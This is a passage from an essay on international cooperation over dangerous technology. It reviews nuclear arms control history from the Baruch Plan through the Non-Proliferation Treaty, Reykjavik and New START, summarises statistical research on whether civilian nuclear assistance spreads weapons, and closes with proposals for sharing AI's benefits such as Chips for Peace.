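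Politicians are also as susceptible to wording as other people. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Describing outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected the risks they would take. They were also more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep to the status quo and to persist with a course in which they had already invested heavily. A government that has spent heavily on winning a race may therefore be less willing than its voters to change course. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently elites and the public make decisions.

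Volunteers in these studies usually hear one message and respond immediately, whereas a minister hears from intelligence agencies, companies and the opposition for months and has to consider what the rival will do. In a stag hunt, a government needs confidence that its rival will cooperate, and a message that inspires its own citizens does not provide that. A message that inspires the rival's citizens might, if their leader would lose support at home for racing. Beijing can watch American voters for signs that this would happen, but Washington has much less evidence about China because Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out.

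## Nuclear history: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Reykjavik

Nuclear weapons forced governments to decide whether to give up a weapon that a rival might keep, a choice that volunteers in laboratory experiments never face. The United States and the Soviet Union began discussing it in 1946. Nearly every proposal since then has promised both a better future and an escape from disaster, so those promises explain little about which proposals succeeded. Success depended more on what each side would have to reveal or give up, and on who would have to go first.

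### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on aims for atomic energy before anyone had a plan to achieve them. In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they joined Britain in calling for a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly told the commission to propose ways of sharing atomic science for peaceful ends and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a public that expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in the next major war, but also expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines.

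In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department worked out how to pursue both aims at once. Their Acheson-Lilienthal report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), rejected the idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Making reactor fuel and making bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch all of them. One large uranium-enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would know less about new methods than the people they were checking, and few good scientists would want such "dreary" work. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

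The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity. Countries could still do research and generate power under licence. Because only the Authority could lawfully operate an enrichment plant, any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The Authority would do its own research to keep its staff up to date, and would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

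Barnard and colleagues insisted that the plan not be "wholly negative, suppressive, and police-like". They wanted to encourage peaceful uses partly for their own sake and partly because a body that did interesting work could recruit the people it needed to detect cheating. This is a more practical argument for a joint project than the claim that a shared vision creates trust.

Some of the technical assumptions were wrong. The advisers thought the Authority could treat reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is not possible. They also assumed uranium was scarce enough to control, but Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes that by the 1950s it was clear that uranium was too abundant for that.

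President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the commission. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the advisers had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could veto. His plan also required an early survey of uranium deposits, but the United States would stop making bombs only once the controls were working.

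Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), appealed to both fear and hope. He told the delegates to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". But like today's advocates of positive visions, he also said that "terror is not enough" to stop people using the bomb, and asked for "the conquest of fear, and the substitution of hope".

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, understood why Moscow disliked Baruch's version. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that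 the plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. About two weeks before the commission's vote, a committee of the whole General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments. It included most of the wording that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had wanted, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The governments agreed that disarmament was desirable but could not agree on who should disarm first.

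Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and does not seem to have feared the weapon or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials were not very worried either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to catch up, but it tested a bomb in 1949. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where American bombers could strike the Soviet programme.

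Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is in effect a single case, and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. But the case is hard to square with the view that a shared vision is enough to produce cooperation, or that a shared threat is, because the rivals had publicly endorsed a common aim and people in both countries had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Fear also led some people away from cooperation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war while it was still the only country with atomic bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

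### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in 1953. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the United States had by then tested a hydrogen bomb, and a panel under Robert Oppenheimer had warned the government that the nuclear threat had changed since 1946. In his address to the United Nations, *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech* (1953), he said that any danger in the world was "shared by all" and that hope "should be shared by all". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity.

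The proposal also served American interests. Davenport (2022) explains in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's archival history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that Eisenhower hoped to limit the future Soviet arsenal by pressing Moscow to give up nuclear material. He wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Soviet leaders could also work out that a plan meant to benefit everyone would give the United States this advantage.

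The two powers never jointly stocked the bank, and the United States dropped the idea during the negotiations. The agency created in 1957, based in Vienna, had the tasks of promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking that nobody diverted it to weapons. Eisenhower's speech had not mentioned inspections, or "safeguards", as diplomats call them. Negotiators added them when they realised that sharing nuclear material could help countries build bombs. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted to use inspections to restrict their access to the technology. The Agency took two years to hire its first inspector and did not carry out an inspection until 1962.

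Critics regard Atoms for Peace as largely propaganda. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes it as political cover for the biggest nuclear build-up in American history. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, Soviet officials called it propaganda at the time, and Oppenheimer dismissed its supposed link to disarmament as sentimental. Strong's study of Eisenhower's arms control policy concludes that the proposal had its greatest impact when Eisenhower announced it, and that talks with Moscow made very little progress.

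Defenders of Atoms for Peace reply that Eisenhower's hope of limiting Soviet fissile material was a real, if self-interested, arms control aim, and that the Agency became more useful than the speech that led to it. Roehrlich argues that the Agency's two tasks depended on each other, because countries accepted inspectors in return for access to technology. Both views can be right. Atoms for Peace failed to slow the arms race, and its publicity value did not depend on success. But it created an organisation that both superpowers belonged to and used once they had a stronger reason to cooperate. Researchers have used statistics to study the separate question of whether the aid helped more countries build bombs.

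### After the missile crisis

That reason came in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". It was cheap and did not limit anyone's weapons. Each side wanted to reach the other in an emergency and gained nothing by ignoring the other's messages, so the agreement needed no inspectors.

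A test ban was harder to agree on, though the two sides had been discussing one since 1958, as people became alarmed about radioactive fallout in milk and in children's bones. They disagreed about how to detect underground tests, which other countries might mistake for earthquakes. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance.

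Kennedy had given a speech in June at American University in Washington. "We all breathe the same air," he said. "We all cherish our children's future." The Soviet press printed the speech in full, so it is one of the few hopeful messages in this history that clearly reached the rival's citizens. Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow, so the speech did not bring about the talks, though it may have made them easier.

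The signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, which ended most of the fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign. Signatories complied well with the treaty, but it did much less to restrain the development of new weapons.

The superpowers also had a common rival in China. Kennedy hoped that the ban would hinder China's nuclear programme, and he told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev might take action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Cameron, in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control throughout the Cold War to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to war. On this reading, much of their cooperation was an alliance against newcomers,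 similar to the common-enemy method that Sherif rejected at his summer camp.

The timing still suggests that fear did more than hope to produce cooperation. In the nine years before the Cuban missile crisis, talk of peaceful nuclear energy had produced little cooperation on inspection. Afterwards, Roehrlich's history gives many examples of the superpowers working together to strengthen the International Atomic Energy Agency, starting with rules in 1964 and 1965 for inspecting every type of reactor. The crisis frightened both leaders at once, which no speech or report had done. It led them first to measures that required little sacrifice from them, and to rules that mostly restricted other countries.

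### The bargain of 1968

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to prevent that. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Four of its articles contain most of the bargain.

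| Article | Promise | Who mainly has to act | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | States without them | Agency inspections and national intelligence |
| III | To accept Agency inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use | States without nuclear weapons | The Agency can report violations to the Security Council |
| IV | To respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and help others to use it | States with the technology | No agreed measure of how much help is enough |
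| VI | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | The five nuclear-weapon states | No deadline and no inspectors |

The states without nuclear weapons made precise promises that are open to inspection, but received vague ones in return, and this imbalance has caused quarrels ever since. According to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), the states without nuclear weapons complain that disarmament has been too slow and nuclear cooperation too limited. The nuclear-weapon states reply that they have cut their arsenals a great deal and shared plenty of technology.

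The treaty has nevertheless lasted and gained wide membership. In 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely, and by October 2017 the United Nations listed 190 parties. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Of the four that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

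The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an exchange of benefits, but peaceful nuclear technology was only one of them, and it is hard to say how much that offer achieved. A country that gave up nuclear weapons also got its neighbours' promise to do the same, which may have been worth more to it than a research reactor. Allies of the United States could rely on American weapons for protection, and many other members could not have built a bomb anyway. The superpowers had their own strong reasons to want the treaty. Davenport notes that Washington put agreement with Moscow ahead of its plans to share nuclear weapons more widely with its European allies.

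The inspections were also weaker than Article III suggests. A committee that met from 1970 to draft the rules kept them as unintrusive as possible, and uranium suppliers won an exemption for raw materials. Governments expected the risk of exposure, sanctions and losing technical help to deter cheating, but Iraq and North Korea cheated anyway. In 1997 the Agency's members approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

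A benefit bargain can also fail because the party providing the benefit withdraws it. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme and admitted more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the Agency was reporting that Iran had complied. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran kept to the deal at first, then began to abandon its commitments as the sanctions tightened. A conditional cooperator in the repeated game described earlier behaves the same way once the other side has defected.

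### Reykjavik

By the mid-1980s, the leaders of both superpowers wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan called for their total elimination in his second inaugural address in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to get rid of them all by 2000. Both men also feared nuclear war. At their first meeting, in Geneva in 1985, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 then showed Gorbachev how much harm a single reactor could do.

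Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. After two days of bargaining over ever larger cuts, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied they could do it. But Gorbachev insisted that, for ten years, the United States confine work on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

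Each leader's position made sense given what he feared. Reagan wanted the shield as insurance in case someone cheated or a new nuclear power appeared. Gorbachev feared that the Americans would complete it while the Soviet Union was scrapping its missiles. When Reagan offered to share the technology, Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share equipment for oil wells or dairies. However sincere Reagan was, Gorbachev could not hold a later president to the offer. Drexler's hope that defensive technology will reassure rivals faces the same problem, which at Reykjavik kept two leaders who wanted the same outcome from agreeing.

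Even without the dispute over the shield, Reagan and Gorbachev might have struggled to carry out the agreement, because both had moved well ahead of the people whose support they needed. American military chiefs and European allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter the larger Soviet armies, and they were alarmed by how far Reagan had been willing to go. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to see him a month later and obtained a public statement that the West would keep its nuclear deterrent.

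In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on medium-range missiles include limits on the missile shield, which made a narrower deal possible. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had recently released from internal exile, was among those arguing that the Soviet Union could counter such a shield at much lower cost. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

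The Soviet Union, which had once treated foreign inspectors as spies, accepted inspections at its missile bases and a permanent American presence outside a missile factory. The United States had earlier demanded the right to inspect almost any site at short notice. It dropped the demand after Soviet negotiators showed that they might agree, because American officials had second thoughts about letting Soviet inspectors into their own secret facilities.

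The shared vision probably deserves some of the credit. It led the leaders to discuss much deeper cuts than their officials had been considering. In Reykjavik they agreed on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 included the same limits. But there were other reasons for the 1987 deal, because the new American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms. He had wanted abolition all along, so his change of mind about the shield came from a new estimate of the threat it posed.

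The 1987 treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. By then the leaders who had shared the vision were long out of office.

### Abolition without the nuclear powers

In 2007, four prominent former American officials, including Reagan's secretary of state George Shultz, cited Reykjavik in a newspaper article calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. In Prague on 5 April 2009, President Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking such a world, though he added that it might not happen in his lifetime and that his country would keep an effective arsenal until then. A few days earlier, he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had jointly endorsed the same goal.

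The main result was New START, which the two presidents signed in Prague in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. To win enough votes in the Senate, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. When he proposed cutting the long-range arsenals by up to another third in 2013, Russia showed little interest, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. The declared aim had not resolved this dispute, which had also ended the talks in Reykjavik.

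Other governments and campaigners lost patience and proceeded without the nuclear powers. They stressed the suffering that any use of nuclear weapons would cause, so this movement, too, combined a vision of abolition with a warning of disaster. The governments negotiated a treaty through the General Assembly, where a majority could outvote any objectors. As Rosenthal and colleagues note, every state with nuclear weapons boycotted the negotiations, as did many of their allies. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess such weapons. It took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

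Supporters hope that the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable, though this effect could take decades to appear. So far it has not removed any warheads. Most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 treaty, so it required little more of them, and the countries that would have had to change their behaviour did not join.

The agreements between Washington and Moscow have meanwhile collapsed. Wasil and colleagues write that Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as before. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. New START expired in February 2026 without a formal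 agreement to keep observing them, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits.

The world has about 12,000 nuclear weapons, down from some 70,000 in 1986, but China has been adding to its arsenal. American officials want China to take part in any new agreement. China has refused to join three-way talks, arguing that the United States and Russia have many times more warheads and should cut theirs first.

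## Did sharing nuclear technology limit the spread of weapons?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build weapons. Among bargains that offer benefits in return for restraint, it is the one researchers can best test with statistics. Supporters expect countries that receive nuclear help to be less likely to seek a bomb, because they have inspectors to satisfy and something to lose. Critics expect these countries to be more likely to seek one, because reactors and trained scientists make a bomb cheaper, so less provocation is needed to start building it.

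Almost everything in a weapons programme also has a civilian use. Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, gives the example of a hospital machine that breaks up kidney stones. The machine needs a precise electronic switch of a kind that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Iraq was under an embargo in 1998, but medical equipment was exempt. That year it bought several of the machines and ordered 120 extra switches as "spare parts", though the extra switches never arrived.

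### Two thousand agreements

Fuhrmann (*Spreading Temptation*, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or building research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

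In his thesis, an earlier version of this research, Fuhrmann counted the agreements that had entitled each country to nuclear help by each year. He then estimated how this total changed the chance that a country without a weapons programme would start one. After allowing for wealth, industry, military disputes and other influences, he found that each extra agreement raised the chance by about 11 per cent. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year Fuhrmann gives for the start of its weapons programme. He added the eight increases to get a rise of 88 per cent, but in this kind of model they multiply, so the rise is about 130 per cent.

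Other influences mattered more than agreements to share nuclear technology. Having a long-standing rival made a country almost ten times as likely to start a weapons programme, and having a basic industrial capacity made it more than four times as likely. Matching the effect of a rival would take about 21 extra agreements, but the average country signed only about 15 in half a century.

These estimates rest on very few events. By the start dates used for the 11 per cent figure, only 13 countries began weapons programmes between 1950 and 2000, and the model uses 12 variables to explain them. With so few cases, the result can depend heavily on which variables a researcher includes. When Fuhrmann included only the agreements, each one raised the chance of starting a programme by only about 2 per cent.

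The thesis also compares countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with otherwise similar countries that had not. By one set of dates for when weapons programmes began, signatories were about 90 per cent less likely to start one. By another set, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Even the larger difference would not show that the treaty restrained anyone, because countries with no interest in a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign.

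Individual cases show how help might lead to weapons. India used a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water to make its first nuclear device, which it tested in 1974, and much of this help came before India had shown a strong interest in explosives. American training helped South African engineers make progress in enriching uranium, and South African officials later said that the weapons programme grew out of a "technological can-do mentality". But South Africa was also becoming isolated and worried about Cuban troops in Angola, so it had other reasons to want a bomb.

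*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses to Fuhrmann's article by Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, published in the same journal. Kroenig's own research links proliferation to a much narrower kind of help. He found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb design, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. If only this help is dangerous, suppliers can safely share reactors and training as long as they withhold sensitive assistance, whereas if Fuhrmann is right, no category of nuclear help is safe to share.

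Fuhrmann had included Kroenig's measure of sensitive help in some of his models. In those models, the number of ordinary agreements still predicted which countries would start a weapons programme, though less firmly, while sensitive help predicted this in only some of them. Both researchers could be right about different stages, since general knowledge may be enough to tempt a country into starting a programme, but it may need much more specific knowledge to succeed.

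### Who asks for help, and who gets it

A country that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign as many nuclear agreements as it can. Its desire for a bomb would then cause both the agreements and the weapons programme, so the agreements would predict the programme even if they contributed nothing to it. Counting only agreements signed before a programme began does not fully solve this problem, because leaders may want a bomb for years before they order one.

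Suppliers also choose which countries to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons influenced these choices. According to the thesis, suppliers favoured their military allies and countries with which they shared an enemy. Countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely.

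This makes the agreements a poor test of the treaty's bargain, because suppliers who gave more to countries pursuing weapons were rewarding what the bargain was meant to discourage. Fuhrmann's results are evidence about what happens when governments share nuclear technology to improve relations with other countries, which was usually their reason for sharing it.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, came closer to testing the bargain. They studied the technical help that the International Atomic Energy Agency has given its members since 1972, which is part of what countries were supposed to get for renouncing weapons. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel, were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They argue that this is because such help makes a weapons programme cheaper.

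The Agency is less likely than a government to choose recipients for their usefulness against an enemy, so the suppliers' motives are less likely to explain this result. But recipients still choose what to ask for, and a government considering a bomb has a particular reason to ask about the fuel cycle. There are also even fewer cases. By the dates Fuhrmann used for his main estimate, only seven countries started weapons programmes in 1972 or later.

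### Power stations and their fuel

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power stations were not among the most tempted to build bombs. This is evidence against the idea that civilian technology creates that temptation. He counted 28 countries that had built, started building or inherited power reactors by 2009 and had never pursued nuclear weapons. In the table, a country-year is one country observed for one year between 1954 and 2000.

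| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support the critics, but the higher rate comes from only four programmes. One of them was Iran's, which began while work on the country's only power reactor was at a standstill. The single programme in the second row was Argentina's, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

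Countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller allowed for that, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. In seven of his nine main models, nuclear power was associated with a lower likelihood of seeking weapons, though none of these results was statistically significant. With so few programmes, as Miller acknowledges, his tests could miss a real effect, but they are evidence against a large one.

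Nuclear power also did not clearly help countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Nine of these countries had an energy programme when they succeeded or gave up, or still had one if they were still trying. Four of the nine acquired weapons, compared with three of the eight countries without a programme. North Korea is counted among the eight but arguably belongs with the nine, because foreign companies briefly worked on a power reactor there. Moving it would change the success rates from 44 and 38 per cent to 50 and 29 per cent, so the comparison depends too much on one country to settle the question.

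Miller thinks nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, partly because it attracts attention. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a power reactor operating or under construction, and 52 per cent of the time if it did not. The United States was also more than three times as likely to impose sanctions in a given year on a country with a reactor as on one without.

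But American analysts were hardly more accurate about countries with reactors, judging them correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for countries without them. The main difference was that their errors were more often overestimates and less often underestimates. Visible civilian technology made analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. That suspicion is useful for deterring a weapons programme, but dangerous if it leads to an attack.

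A government can develop nuclear weapons secretly without building power stations. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign country soon supplied a large reactor. Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium instead, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the work. Israel and North Korea secretly built reactors to make plutonium, also without an energy programme as cover.

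The other reason is that many countries with nuclear power depend on imported fuel, which for most reactors is enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made the fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which requires buyers to accept inspections. A country that relies on imported fuel risks losing part of its electricity supply if suppliers catch it building a bomb.

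Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, its officials had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice, and supplied it subject to American inspections. In this way, the energy programme helped to prevent a Swedish bomb.

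Taiwan came under the same pressure after it had already started a weapons programme. Most of the officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. However, the United States had also threatened to withdraw its military protection, which may have mattered more than fuel because both governments had dangerous neighbours.

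Dependence on foreign supplies did not stop every country from building nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both used energy programmes to justify building plants that later supplied material for their weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries in the late 1970s but waived them because it had other priorities. France built reactors that could make both electricity and plutonium without foreign supplies, and it never faced American sanctions.

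Miller and Fuhrmann reach such different conclusions partly because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power and never started building a power reactor. They might have received training, a research reactor or nothing at all, but they did not come to rely on imported fuel for their electricity. If both are right, the kind of benefit matters more than the amount, because a supplier can stop delivering fuel to a country that has decided to cheat but can't take back knowledge.

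### The scientists of Yugoslavia

Civil nuclear assistance can also weaken a weapons programme by giving its scientists other options. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, criticises most researchers for assuming that a recipient simply gets whatever a supplier gives. Building a bomb also requires skilled people to spend years on a secret project that much of the world condemns. Scientists who have trained abroad and know foreign colleagues are harder to command, because they can leave for a better job or stay and argue.

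Hymans tested whether foreign help reliably moves a country towards a bomb by studying Yugoslavia under Tito. The United States, the Soviet Union and European countries gave Yugoslavia generous nuclear help when controls on its use were minimal. But Yugoslav scientists' foreign ties made them more likely to emigrate or challenge the regime, which hastened the collapse of the nuclear programme.

One country cannot show how common this is, and Hymans accepts that foreign help made some countries more able to build weapons. A statistical study by Philipp Bleek gives his argument some support. Bleek's models confirmed neither Fuhrmann's findings nor Kroenig's, and in some of them countries that received civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe the help was the reason, and suspected his models had missed something.

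Yugoslavia also shows how uncertain the basic data are. One of the two lists of weapons programmes in Fuhrmann's thesis has Yugoslavia pursuing a bomb from 1948 to 1963 and from 1982 to 1987, while the other leaves it out. Disagreements like this can change a study's results when there are only about a dozen programmes to explain.

### Sanctions and superpower collusion

The record of sanctions against countries that are building nuclear weapons looks poor. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that this is because the countries most vulnerable to sanctions never start building them. In the late 1970s, American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, which gave governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection strong reasons not to begin a weapons programme. The governments that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, and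 sanctions failed to stop them.

Miller supports this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset on American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his work. H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, later published a discussion of his book on the subject. The reviewers, who included Fuhrmann, broadly welcomed the argument.

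The cause of the decline in new weapons programmes is hard to establish, because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start. The number could have fallen because most countries that wanted a bomb and could build one had already tried. More countries were also joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same period, and suppliers were tightening their rules. Miller's finding that dependence on the United States predicts restraint is stronger evidence than the decline, because those other changes affected countries whether or not they depended on the United States.

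Sanctions are hard to classify as an appeal to either shared hopes or fear of a common disaster. South Korea only had to believe that it would lose American support, whether or not it shared the American vision of nuclear technology or thought a South Korean bomb would endanger the world. But the threat worked only because South Korea was already receiving that support, so the sanctions enforced a bargain based on benefits that went well beyond nuclear technology. The leverage may not last, since the United States has lost much of its share of the nuclear market. Miller (2019) has proposed steps to keep sanctions "a viable tool".

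During the Cold War, such threats could work only if the other superpower did not offer the same benefits without conditions. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain the nonproliferation regime as a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop the spread of weapons, including to their own allies and clients. The Soviet Union used its control of nuclear fuel and safeguards to manage its clients' programmes, much as the United States did.

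H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) likewise describes new historical work in which the superpowers "colluded to prevent proliferation not out of any noble goal". This challenges the common account of the treaty as mainly an exchange between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. If the superpowers were mainly protecting their joint dominance, as Cameron also argues, the promise of peaceful technology helped make the treaty acceptable to the countries it restricted. Their interest in protecting that dominance would explain why the superpowers cooperated on this issue while they competed on nearly every other.

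### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, takes its name from Eisenhower's programme. Under the proposal, the United States and its democratic allies would lead a coalition whose members made three commitments. They would regulate their own most advanced AI to protect public safety and global security, and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. To stop outsiders from undermining these two commitments, they would also take measures such as restricting exports of AI chips and access to cloud computing.

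The third commitment is the main answer to the finding that sharing can spread the danger. In the 1950s, governments shared nuclear technology first and added serious inspections and export rules after some recipients had learned what they needed. O'Keefe would introduce the restrictions and the benefits together. This would also make the benefits conditional, which nuclear help often was not, as long as members were willing to expel a useful ally that broke the rules. The American waivers for India and Pakistan give reason to doubt that they always would be.

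*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and co-authors, surveys ways to share AI's benefits. It distinguishes three options: sharing the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the money those systems earn. It proposes no single bargain with fixed terms, so a government that used one of these options to win support for AI rules would have to decide what to require in return. The nuclear evidence suggests that the three options carry quite different risks.

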